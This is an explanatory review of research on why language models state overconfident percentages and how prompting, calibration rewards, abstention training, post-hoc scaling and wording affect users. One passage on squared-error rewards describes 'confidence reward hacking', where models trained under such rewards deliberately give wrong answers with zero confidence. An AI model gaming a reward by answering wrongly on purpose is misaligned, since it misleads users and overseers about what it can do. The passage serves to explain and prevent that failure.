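In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues suggested that models may be overconfident because they imitate how people express confidence. Base models could learn to do this from predicting text. If people mostly write a percentage when they feel sure, a model that predicts text well will learn to write high percentages too. Those percentages could match what a person would write and still overstate how likely the model's own answers are to be right.

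The nearly constant, high percentages on SimpleQA fit this explanation, but a reward model that favours confidence could produce the same pattern.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) searched training data for the source of models' stated confidence. They mainly studied OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply to it. They then estimated each text's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar direction to training on the model's reply.

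Xia and colleagues compared the influence of texts in pairs, with one text about the question and one about confidence. For OLMo2-13B, the text about confidence usually had more influence, and the text about the question did in about 44% of pairs. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the text about the question had more influence in about 59% of pairs, and it also tended to have more influence for the older OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

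Their evidence for this is mixed because it depends on the model and the measure. By average influence score, even OLMo2-13B relied more on texts about the question. The results also barely changed when the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation. They take this to mean the method is robust, but it also means the method explains little about why a model states 95% rather than 60%.

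The study did not test whether models repeat the round, high percentages in their training text. A more direct test would compare those percentages with the ones models state, or retrain a model after changing the percentages in its training text.

The base models' poor percentages in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study are weak evidence that models copy people, even though those models had learned only to predict text. The researchers adjusted for how likely a model was to produce each percentage when given no question, which should have removed much of any general habit of writing 90% or 95%.

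### Which causes have the best evidence?

Post-training is the best-supported cause of inflated percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration was worse after instruction tuning in all six models they compared. Reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, which could explain this, and Leng and colleagues tested that explanation by training models. The second-best-supported cause is a model's bias towards its own answers. This bias appeared across several kinds of question and in GPT-5.2, but the experiment probably overstates its effect on calibration. Imitation is plausible but has the least support of the three, because the available test doesn't examine the percentages themselves.

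Right-or-wrong scoring and the limits of pretraining are the weakest explanations for why models state confidence percentages that are too high. Both are supported by mathematical proofs, but those proofs show why models give false answers, which these two factors would explain better than any others.

Reinforcement learning is the cause of overconfidence with the best evidence, but it may not have the largest effect. Before reinforcement learning, Leng and colleagues' Llama and Mistral models already stated about 94% or 95% confidence while getting only about half the questions right. Most of the models' overconfidence must therefore have come from pretraining or supervised training. There is much less evidence about what leads models to state high percentages in those stages.

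## What makes stated confidence more accurate?

Researchers have tried changing the prompt, training models to report their confidence honestly, and correcting the percentages afterwards. A lower calibration error alone doesn't show that a method worked, because a model can achieve one by stating its average accuracy on every question. A good method should also preserve or improve discrimination without making the answers less accurate.

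### Asking in a different way

Models are usually prompted to give an answer together with their confidence in it as a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues instead had models give several best guesses, each with the probability that it was right. Like the answer options in Chhikara's test, this makes a model consider alternatives, but the model generates them itself, so the prompt doesn't reveal the right answer.

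Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, went further by asking for confidence and answers in separate prompts. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, one prompt shows the model ten questions and asks it to estimate, without answering them, how many it can answer correctly. The other asks only for the answers. If the model estimates six, its confidence counts as 60% on each of the ten questions.

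For comparison, they also used a quiz prompt, in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The table shows the average ECE on nine sets of multiple-choice science questions, from high school to expert level. The averages are recalculated from the results for each set, because the paper swaps the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with each other.

| Model | Answer with a percentage | Several guesses | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
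|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

Asking the models to estimate their confidence without answering the question gave the lowest error in stated confidence for all three models and left their accuracy almost unchanged. Asking for several guesses also reduced this error, but it lowered accuracy by up to four percentage points.

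The last two columns differ mainly in whether the model had already answered, so answering seems to raise confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models favour their own answers could explain this, since a model that hasn't answered yet has no answer of its own to favour. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that producing an answer dominates the model's processing, and it defaults to a percentage it habitually gives. They didn't test either explanation.

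The method also lowered confidence on easy questions. All three models got about 90% or more of the high school biology questions right, and the method raised their expected calibration error (ECE) on those questions from 0.02–0.03 to 0.06–0.11.

On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's confidence was 87% with the usual prompt, but its accuracy was 31%. When it estimated its score without answering, its confidence averaged 25% and its accuracy was 36%. (The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for this, but ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between the two averages.) On 100 easier questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o got 74% right, and its confidence was 75% without answering and 77% with the usual prompt. GPT-4o was therefore more confident on the harder set with the usual prompt, and only its estimates made without answering reflected the difference in difficulty.

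However, one estimate for ten questions can't show which answers are wrong. The method can indicate that a batch of questions is hard, but Xu and colleagues do not report whether it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking a model to look for flaws

Mei and colleagues had reasoning models examine their answers after giving them. The model first answers a question, showing its reasoning and stating its confidence. A new session then receives that reasoning and states its own confidence in the answer. The new session can't change the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

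The second prompt had three versions: a neutral request to think about the reasoning, a more critical request to identify its flaws, and a most critical version that also hid the original confidence. In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer is 1969. When asked to find flaws, the model replied that the reasoning relied on guesses from the two men's biographies, and it lowered its confidence to 20%.

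On SimpleQA, the neutral prompt increased the average calibration error across three models, while both critical prompts reduced it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the three beforehand, became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On one chemistry question, Claude raised its confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 95% under all three prompts, and under one of the critical prompts it found no significant flaws in that answer.

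Asking a model to look for flaws suggests that there are some, so it may lower the model's confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. The most critical prompt did slightly increase calibration error on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate. Mei and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the method made two of the models better at spotting their errors or only more cautious.

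They also compared four ordinary prompts, including one that asked for five guesses, and found little difference on average. Asking for five guesses helped o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, but it made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

Training can reward accurate percentages directly. Suppose a model has a chance *q* of being right and states confidence *c*. A squared-error penalty charges it (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

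*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on *c*, and the first is zero only when *c* = *q*. The model therefore minimizes its expected loss by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, its expected loss is 0.21 when it states 30% and 0.63 when it states 95%.

Many other penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it stated 30%, but 0.30 if it stated 0%. Above a 50% chance, stating 100% would give the lowest expected penalty.

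Scoring a model only on squared error can reward it for deliberately giving wrong answers. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated 0%, its penalty would be zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

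RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by adding a point for a right answer. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

A model that honestly reports its chance *q* of being right then has an expected score of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². This rises with *q*, so the model scores best by answering as well as it can. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.36, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake.

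If RLCR doubled the penalty for squared error, a model that honestly reported a 30% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, and it would again score better by making a deliberate mistake. Tan and colleagues prove that the squared error can have a weight of at most 1 if the reward is to avoid this. They trained models on maths problems and on questions about supplied texts, and report that deliberate errors appeared on some questions under rewards that allowed them, while rewards that met their conditions discouraged such errors.

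RLCR's reward also follows from the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model that states *c* answers at every target *t* below *c* and declines at every higher one. It earns 1 point for a right answer and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. If each target has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the totals over all targets are

right: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

wrong: −∫₀ᶜ 2*t* d*t* = −*c*²

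These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Training with RLCR is therefore like giving a model the same quiz at every possible target at once.

Other weights still reward honesty but penalize errors in one direction more than the other. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. In their experiments, models tended to err in whichever direction their reward penalized less. A developer could counteract overconfidence by choosing a reward that penalizes it more.

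### When nearly every percentage starts near the top

When reinforcement learning rewards a model for honest percentages, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Because a model that never writes "30%" is never rewarded for it, this training can teach the model only about percentages it writes in those attempts.

Wang and colleagues measured the baseline stated confidence of three open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. On a set of maths problems, fewer than 5% of replies stated confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high percentages.

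They also worked out how much this slows learning. The push that training gives towards any one percentage is

π × (*u* − *J*)

where π is the chance that the model writes that percentage, *u* is its expected reward, and *J* is the average reward over everything the model might write. Take a model with a 30% chance of being right that writes "95%" on 98% of its attempts and "30%" on the other 2%. The expected rewards are −0.63 and −0.21, so *J* is −0.62 and the push towards "30%" is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model wrote each figure half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as strong.

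When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model moved towards stating its average accuracy on every question. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. It still used only a few percentages, and training mainly changed how often it used each one. Its confidence also varied little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

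One method adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each reply with a percentage halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the reply's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the right replies get 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which averages 40% across all 50 replies, the true success rate. The researchers then choose equal numbers of replies for every percentage, so that the model practises writing low figures as well as high ones. It learns the percentages from all the chosen replies but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to repeat bad solutions.

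Wang and colleagues report that this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 sets of maths and general reasoning problems, while accuracy stayed similar. It may help less with factual recall, where models are less able to check their answers.

### A failed attempt with Gemma

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested supervised training on factual questions. Cacioli registered his plan in advance, including the results that would make him stop.

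Cacioli used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that stated close to full confidence in 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers but got 57.2% right. The model answered each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions ten times, and Cacioli turned the number of right answers for each question into a target percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He calls this self-consistency, but it requires an answer key because it measures how often the model was right, not just how often it repeated an answer, as answer frequency does.

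The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. The model learned to keep stating high confidence. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell to 49.6%. The plan required stopping after these results.

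Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, a change he had not registered, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run, he shuffled the targets so they no longer matched the questions, and AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore came from the targets' information about each question, not from practice at writing percentages.

The new percentages were still poorly calibrated. Gemma gave about half its answers a confidence of 5% and nearly all the rest 95%. It got 22.3% of the first group right and 77.1% of the second, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. This was much better than before training, when the gap between confidence and accuracy was around 40 points. But accuracy fell again, to 49.7%, so the training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence in them.

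Cacioli estimates that the trained model kept about three-quarters of the information in the ten attempts, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That benchmark is too high because it uses graded attempts at a question to predict whether another attempt at the same question will be right. Probes of Gemma's activations are a fairer comparison. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.837, so the model's stated confidence still left out some of the information in its activations.

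The training transferred only weakly to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have added that much knowledge. The model also changed how it formatted its answers, which may account for much of the increase. The shuffled control can't resolve this question because the grading program could read only 66 of its 498 replies.

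The experiment covers one small model and one training run, and the successful version needs repeating with a plan registered in advance. Still, it suggests that a small model can learn to give useful warnings about factual answers if its training includes enough questions it gets wrong.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Other researchers train models to decline questions instead of stating a low percentage. A simple reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a mistake. A model then earns the most points on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. In practice, training with this reward can make a model decline every question.

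In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the way training compares a group of attempts at the same question. If some attempts are wrong and the rest are "I don't know", declining scores better. If some are right, answering can score better. Early in training, the most common groups that affected how often the model declined contained only wrong answers and "I don't know". These groups pushed the model towards declining in general, including on questions it might have learned to answer. Once every attempt is "I don't know", all scores are equal and learning stops. Llama 3.1 8B reached this state when the researchers trained it with their smallest batch size.

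KARL changes the reward according to how the model does on each question. If at least one of its attempts at a question is right, the model gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for declining or answering wrongly. If none is right, it gains 1 point for declining and loses 1 for a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, half the questions use an ordinary reward that gives no credit for declining, so that the model learns to answer what it can. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

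The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct given attempted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to decline if unsure | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41.2 | −16.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 12.6 |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 23.4 |
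| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 71.9 | 26.0 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL reduced errors while raising accuracy by four points over the untrained model. Compared with a version rewarded only for right answers, its accuracy was nearly 14 points lower and its error rate 27 points lower. If both versions knew the same facts, KARL would have correctly answered about a third of the questions it declined, compared with 72% of those it answered, so it was far better than chance at choosing what to decline.

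KARL's advantage over the fixed reward may come partly from making models answer more often. Suppose a model trained with KARL makes eight attempts at a question, and the other seven all give an answer. Declining is rewarded only if all seven are wrong, so answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above about 20%, instead of 50%. On NaturalQuestions, Qwen2.5 7B answered about half the questions when trained with KARL and only 17% when trained with the fixed reward. KARL scored higher on the paper's own reliability measure, 51.3 to 26.0, but the fixed reward scored higher on correct minus wrong answers, 6.8 to 2.1. KARL led on correct minus wrong in the other seven of the eight comparisons, which covered two models and four sets of questions.

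In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed how often a model declined to answer by changing the reward for declining. They trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, on multiple-choice medical questions and tested it on about 100 more. It declined none of them when the penalty for declining was half a point, 7% when the penalty was a quarter of a point, 78% when there was no penalty, and all of them when declining earned 0.3 points.

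If a model scores 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining, it should answer only when it is more than 65% sure. Granite could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent. It got about 47% right when it had to answer every question, but about 71% of the answers it gave were right when it could decline without penalty. Without that ability, its best policy at the 0.3 reward would be to decline every question. Qwen 3 4B, a stronger model, declined only 41% of the questions at that reward, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

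Training can also fail in the other direction, leaving a model that never declines to answer. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never declined before training, so it had no chance to learn from the reward and never declined afterwards. When Gao and colleagues used only the ordinary reward in KARL's first stage, the model stopped declining altogether, and the second stage didn't restore the behaviour.

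### Correcting percentages afterwards

A developer can also adjust the model's stated percentages without changing the model. To do this, the developer tests the model on questions with known answers and measures how often it is right at each level of confidence. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the correction would replace 90% with 70%, and 60% with 50%.

Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of each percentage by one fixed number. With a divisor of 3, 95% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 61%. It can't move a single percentage from above 50% to below 50%, so it couldn't fix a model that is right 35% of the time when it states 80%. Platt scaling can fix this because it also shifts all the log-odds up or down by a fixed amount. Neither method normally changes how the answers rank by confidence, so discrimination stays the same.

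In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling and temperature scaling to the probabilities that models gave their answers. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling reduced Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.046 to 0.013. They claim substantial reductions for every model, but in their results Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.232 for GPT-4 and from 0.090 to 0.232 for GPT-4o. Temperature scaling also raised it slightly for both models.

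Abbasli and colleagues also split replies into individual claims and corrected the confidence for each. On TriviaQA, they based GPT-4o's confidence in a claim on how often it recurred in repeated replies. This method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.090 for the uncorrected probabilities. But its AUROC was lower (0.623 against 0.765) and its Brier score was worse (0.208 against 0.163), so it was less informative overall despite its almost perfect calibration. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they used GPT-4o's stated confidence instead, and the ECE was 0.412.

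A correction to a chatbot's stated confidence works only if future questions resemble those used to fit it. In Chhikara's tests, GPT-4o stated about 80% confidence on SimpleQA and got 35% right. On TriviaQA, it stated at least 83% and got 90% right. A correction fitted to SimpleQA would lower 80% to 35%, which would leave the model underconfident by around 55 points on TriviaQA. A chatbot's users ask both kinds of question, and its developer has no answer key for what they ask.

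### What search changes

Letting a chatbot search the web improves its answers more than any of these methods. Haas and colleagues note that models with tools answer nearly all SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. High confidence on these questions is then justified, so most of the overconfidence disappears.

However, a test on which models get nearly every question right is a poor measure of how well they judge their own answers. If a model with search got 970 of the 1,000 questions right, researchers would have only 30 wrong answers to check whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

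SimpleQA Verified also probably includes few questions on which search misleads a model, because its creators removed those on which the sources disagreed. Users may ask about something that no page covers, or that several pages describe incorrectly. In Kadavath and colleagues' study, a model became much more confident that it knew an answer when it was given a relevant article. A useful test of confidence with search would also need irrelevant, outdated and false articles, to see whether they raise confidence just as much.

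## What do users learn from a chatbot's confident or hesitant wording?

Users rarely ask a chatbot how sure it is, although many want to know when it is unsure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI systems at least once a month. Knowing when a chatbot is not confident in its answer was important to 79% of them for health questions and 59% for everyday questions such as recipe ideas. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched elsewhere online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

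Most users therefore have only the wording to judge by. The wording helps them if the chatbot hedges when it is likely to be wrong, and if they understand the hedge.

### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) describes a way to test whether a model's hedges match its uncertainty. Researchers split a reply into separate claims and score how decisive each one sounds. For example, a reply might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, but add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". Only the first claim is decisive. The researchers then compare each score with the model's confidence in the claim, which they can estimate by asking the same question many times and checking how many of the new replies contradict the claim. This estimate extends answer frequency from single answers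 to whole sentences.

Suppose a model is asked the same question many times and 95% of its replies say 1961, but its hedge sounds like 50% confidence. The hedge is too strong by 45 points. If the model gave a different year almost every time but one reply stated 1961 flatly, that wording would be far too confident. A model that never hedges can still have a small average gap between wording and consistency if it answers most questions consistently, so a test of this gap needs plenty of questions on which the answers vary. SimpleQA's grades can't replace such a test, because a right answer counts as correct with or without a hedge.

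*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same measure and tries to close the gap by training models on replies whose hedges match the models' uncertainty. A language model scores how decisive each claim sounds, so a good result wouldn't prove that human readers perceive the same degree of doubt. Good hedges may also be hard for models to produce, since confidence phrases predicted accuracy less well than token probabilities did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

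### How much of the model's signal reaches the reader?

In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people 40 questions each, with a chatbot's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants saw no measure of the model's confidence. The researchers measured it separately, using the token probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for short answers.

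| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | MMLU, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA, short answers | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

All three models had a fairly useful signal of which answers were right, but people who read the explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated how likely the answers were to be right on the multiple-choice questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The model correctly answered about 52% of the questions they saw, so their average estimate could have been as high as 81%.

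The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included more answers the model was unsure of than a random sample would. Someone who expected the chatbot to be as accurate as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But this doesn't explain the low AUROC, because people can overestimate overall accuracy and still recognize which answers are more likely to be wrong.

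### Changing the wording and the length

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the phrase. The researchers balanced these styles across the questions, so at this stage the phrase did not indicate whether an answer was right.

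People still gave higher estimates when the chatbot's phrase sounded surer. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, too small a difference to show that either was better. A chatbot that writes a paragraph supporting a wrong date may therefore convince more people than one that gives only the date.

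Steyvers and colleagues then used the responses they already had to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only those in which the phrase happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. For all three models, people's estimates had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC with these responses than with the default explanations. The evidence for the higher AUROC was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, with Bayes factors above 100, and moderate for PaLM 2, at 6.48. A Bayes factor of 6.48 means the results are about six and a half times as likely if the wording makes a difference as if it makes none.

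People can evidently use hedges that reflect a model's confidence. But the researchers matched the phrases to token probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would hedge in the right places by itself. Telling a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

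Knowing which answers to doubt didn't help people find better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the chatbot's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't improve their accuracy, because most didn't know enough to correct the chatbot. Outside an experiment, a user who notices a hedge can look the answer up.

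### Labels, percentages and sources

A developer could also display confidence next to the answer, where users can't miss it. Warren and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. The screenshot showed either no indicator or one of five kinds:

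- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the chatbot's sources
- source icons with wording that expressed confidence or doubt

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. The difference is statistically significant but only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings of low-confidence answers averaged well above the midpoint of 3, so most people can't have treated the indicator as a serious warning. The effect did not differ significantly between indicators shown as percentages and those shown as labels.

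Once the participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference to how much they trusted the chatbot. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. An indicator doesn't help people judge an answer they already know is right or wrong. But the participants were asked about the chatbot's responses in general, and one answer is weak evidence about those.

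Trust fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41), averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should perhaps err towards low confidence, because people react badly to confident mistakes. The fall after high-confidence indicators may be larger partly because trust started higher. If a chatbot regularly understated its confidence, its users might also learn to ignore its warnings.

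Indicators might matter more in ordinary use. The participants judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study it closely.

### What people think the percentage means

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment initial trust was lower with percentages than with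 any other indicator.

Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the ambiguity is real. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how likely it is to be correct. Words such as "likely" and "I guess" don't correspond to a definite probability.

Their own method avoids the problem by making the answer less specific. A model answers the same question many times, and the researchers group the answers by meaning. They start with the most common answer and add the ones closest to it until the set covers a chosen share of the attempts. A language model then writes a claim that fits the set. If a model's answers about the date of Brexit were mostly 2020 but sometimes 2019, the claim might be that Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. The researchers use questions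 with known answers to work out how broad the claims must be to reach a required accuracy. The user gets a plain statement with no hedge to interpret, but loses detail, and SimpleQA might well grade such a reply "not attempted".

### Judging confidence from speed and ability

People also infer confidence when a system expresses none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. Faster choices and correct choices seemed more confident. The robot's average rating was 54.2 and the person's was 45.7, although the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way.

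The difference between confidence ratings for algorithms and people was smaller for general knowledge. When 59 participants watched a person and an algorithm decide which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, they rated the algorithm's confidence at 63.2 on average and the person's at 59.1. They again rated faster answers as more confident, but overall they did not rate right answers as significantly more confident than wrong ones. In a task about recognising emotions in faces, average confidence ratings for people and algorithms did not differ significantly.

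Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to systems they believe to be good at a task. To test this, they had 57 people watch two algorithms, one about 54% accurate and the other about 79%. In a second round, both were about 65% accurate, but people still rated the one that had done better in the first round as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). A chatbot's good answers to easy questions could likewise make its next answer seem more certain, even if the next question is much harder. However, the experiments didn't test chatbots, and the algorithms they used made simple choices without explaining them.

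Speed may have a different effect when a chatbot writes a long reply. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes one account in which a fast answer suggests competence and an opposing one in which a slow answer suggests effort. People rate a poem or painting more highly if they hear that it took longer to make, but they judge slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate. For reasoning models, a long wait may really indicate a hard question, since Zeng and colleagues found that models were less accurate when they reasoned for longer. But the wait also depends on the model and on how busy the servers are.

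A chatbot that declines to answer when it is unsure can be more reliable when it does answer, but users may overlook this cue. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared five versions of a system that differed in how often they refused and whether they explained why. People did not attribute significantly more confidence to the answers of versions that sometimes refused.

### What a user can infer from "90% sure"

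Even a perfectly calibrated percentage helps only users who see it and understand it as the chance that the answer is right. Users are justified in reading "90% sure" as a 10% chance of error only if tests have shown that the model is calibrated on similar questions. Tests on easier questions aren't enough because of the hard-easy effect.

Without such a record, a user can start with a rough idea of how often chatbots get that kind of question right. How much "90% sure" should change this estimate depends on whether the model says it less often when it is wrong. Let *b* be the expected accuracy before the user sees the percentage, *r* the share of right answers for which the model states at least 90%, and *w* the share of wrong ones. The chance that an answer with such a percentage is right is

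*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

Suppose a model states at least 90% for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones.

| Expected accuracy on such questions | Chance of being right if it states at least 90% | Chance of being right if it states less than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 13% |
| 60% | 63% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 75% |

A high percentage hardly changes the estimate, because this model states one for nearly every answer. A lower percentage is rarer and much more informative. Real models differ in how often they state high confidence in a wrong answer, but many of those in the SimpleQA tests did so for most of their wrong answers.

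If a chatbot of this kind says it is 90% sure, the user learns little except that it didn't give one of its rare warnings. The percentage doesn't mean the chatbot has checked its answer, which is very likely to be right if the question is about a well-known fact but may well be wrong if it asks for the exact date of a minor event.
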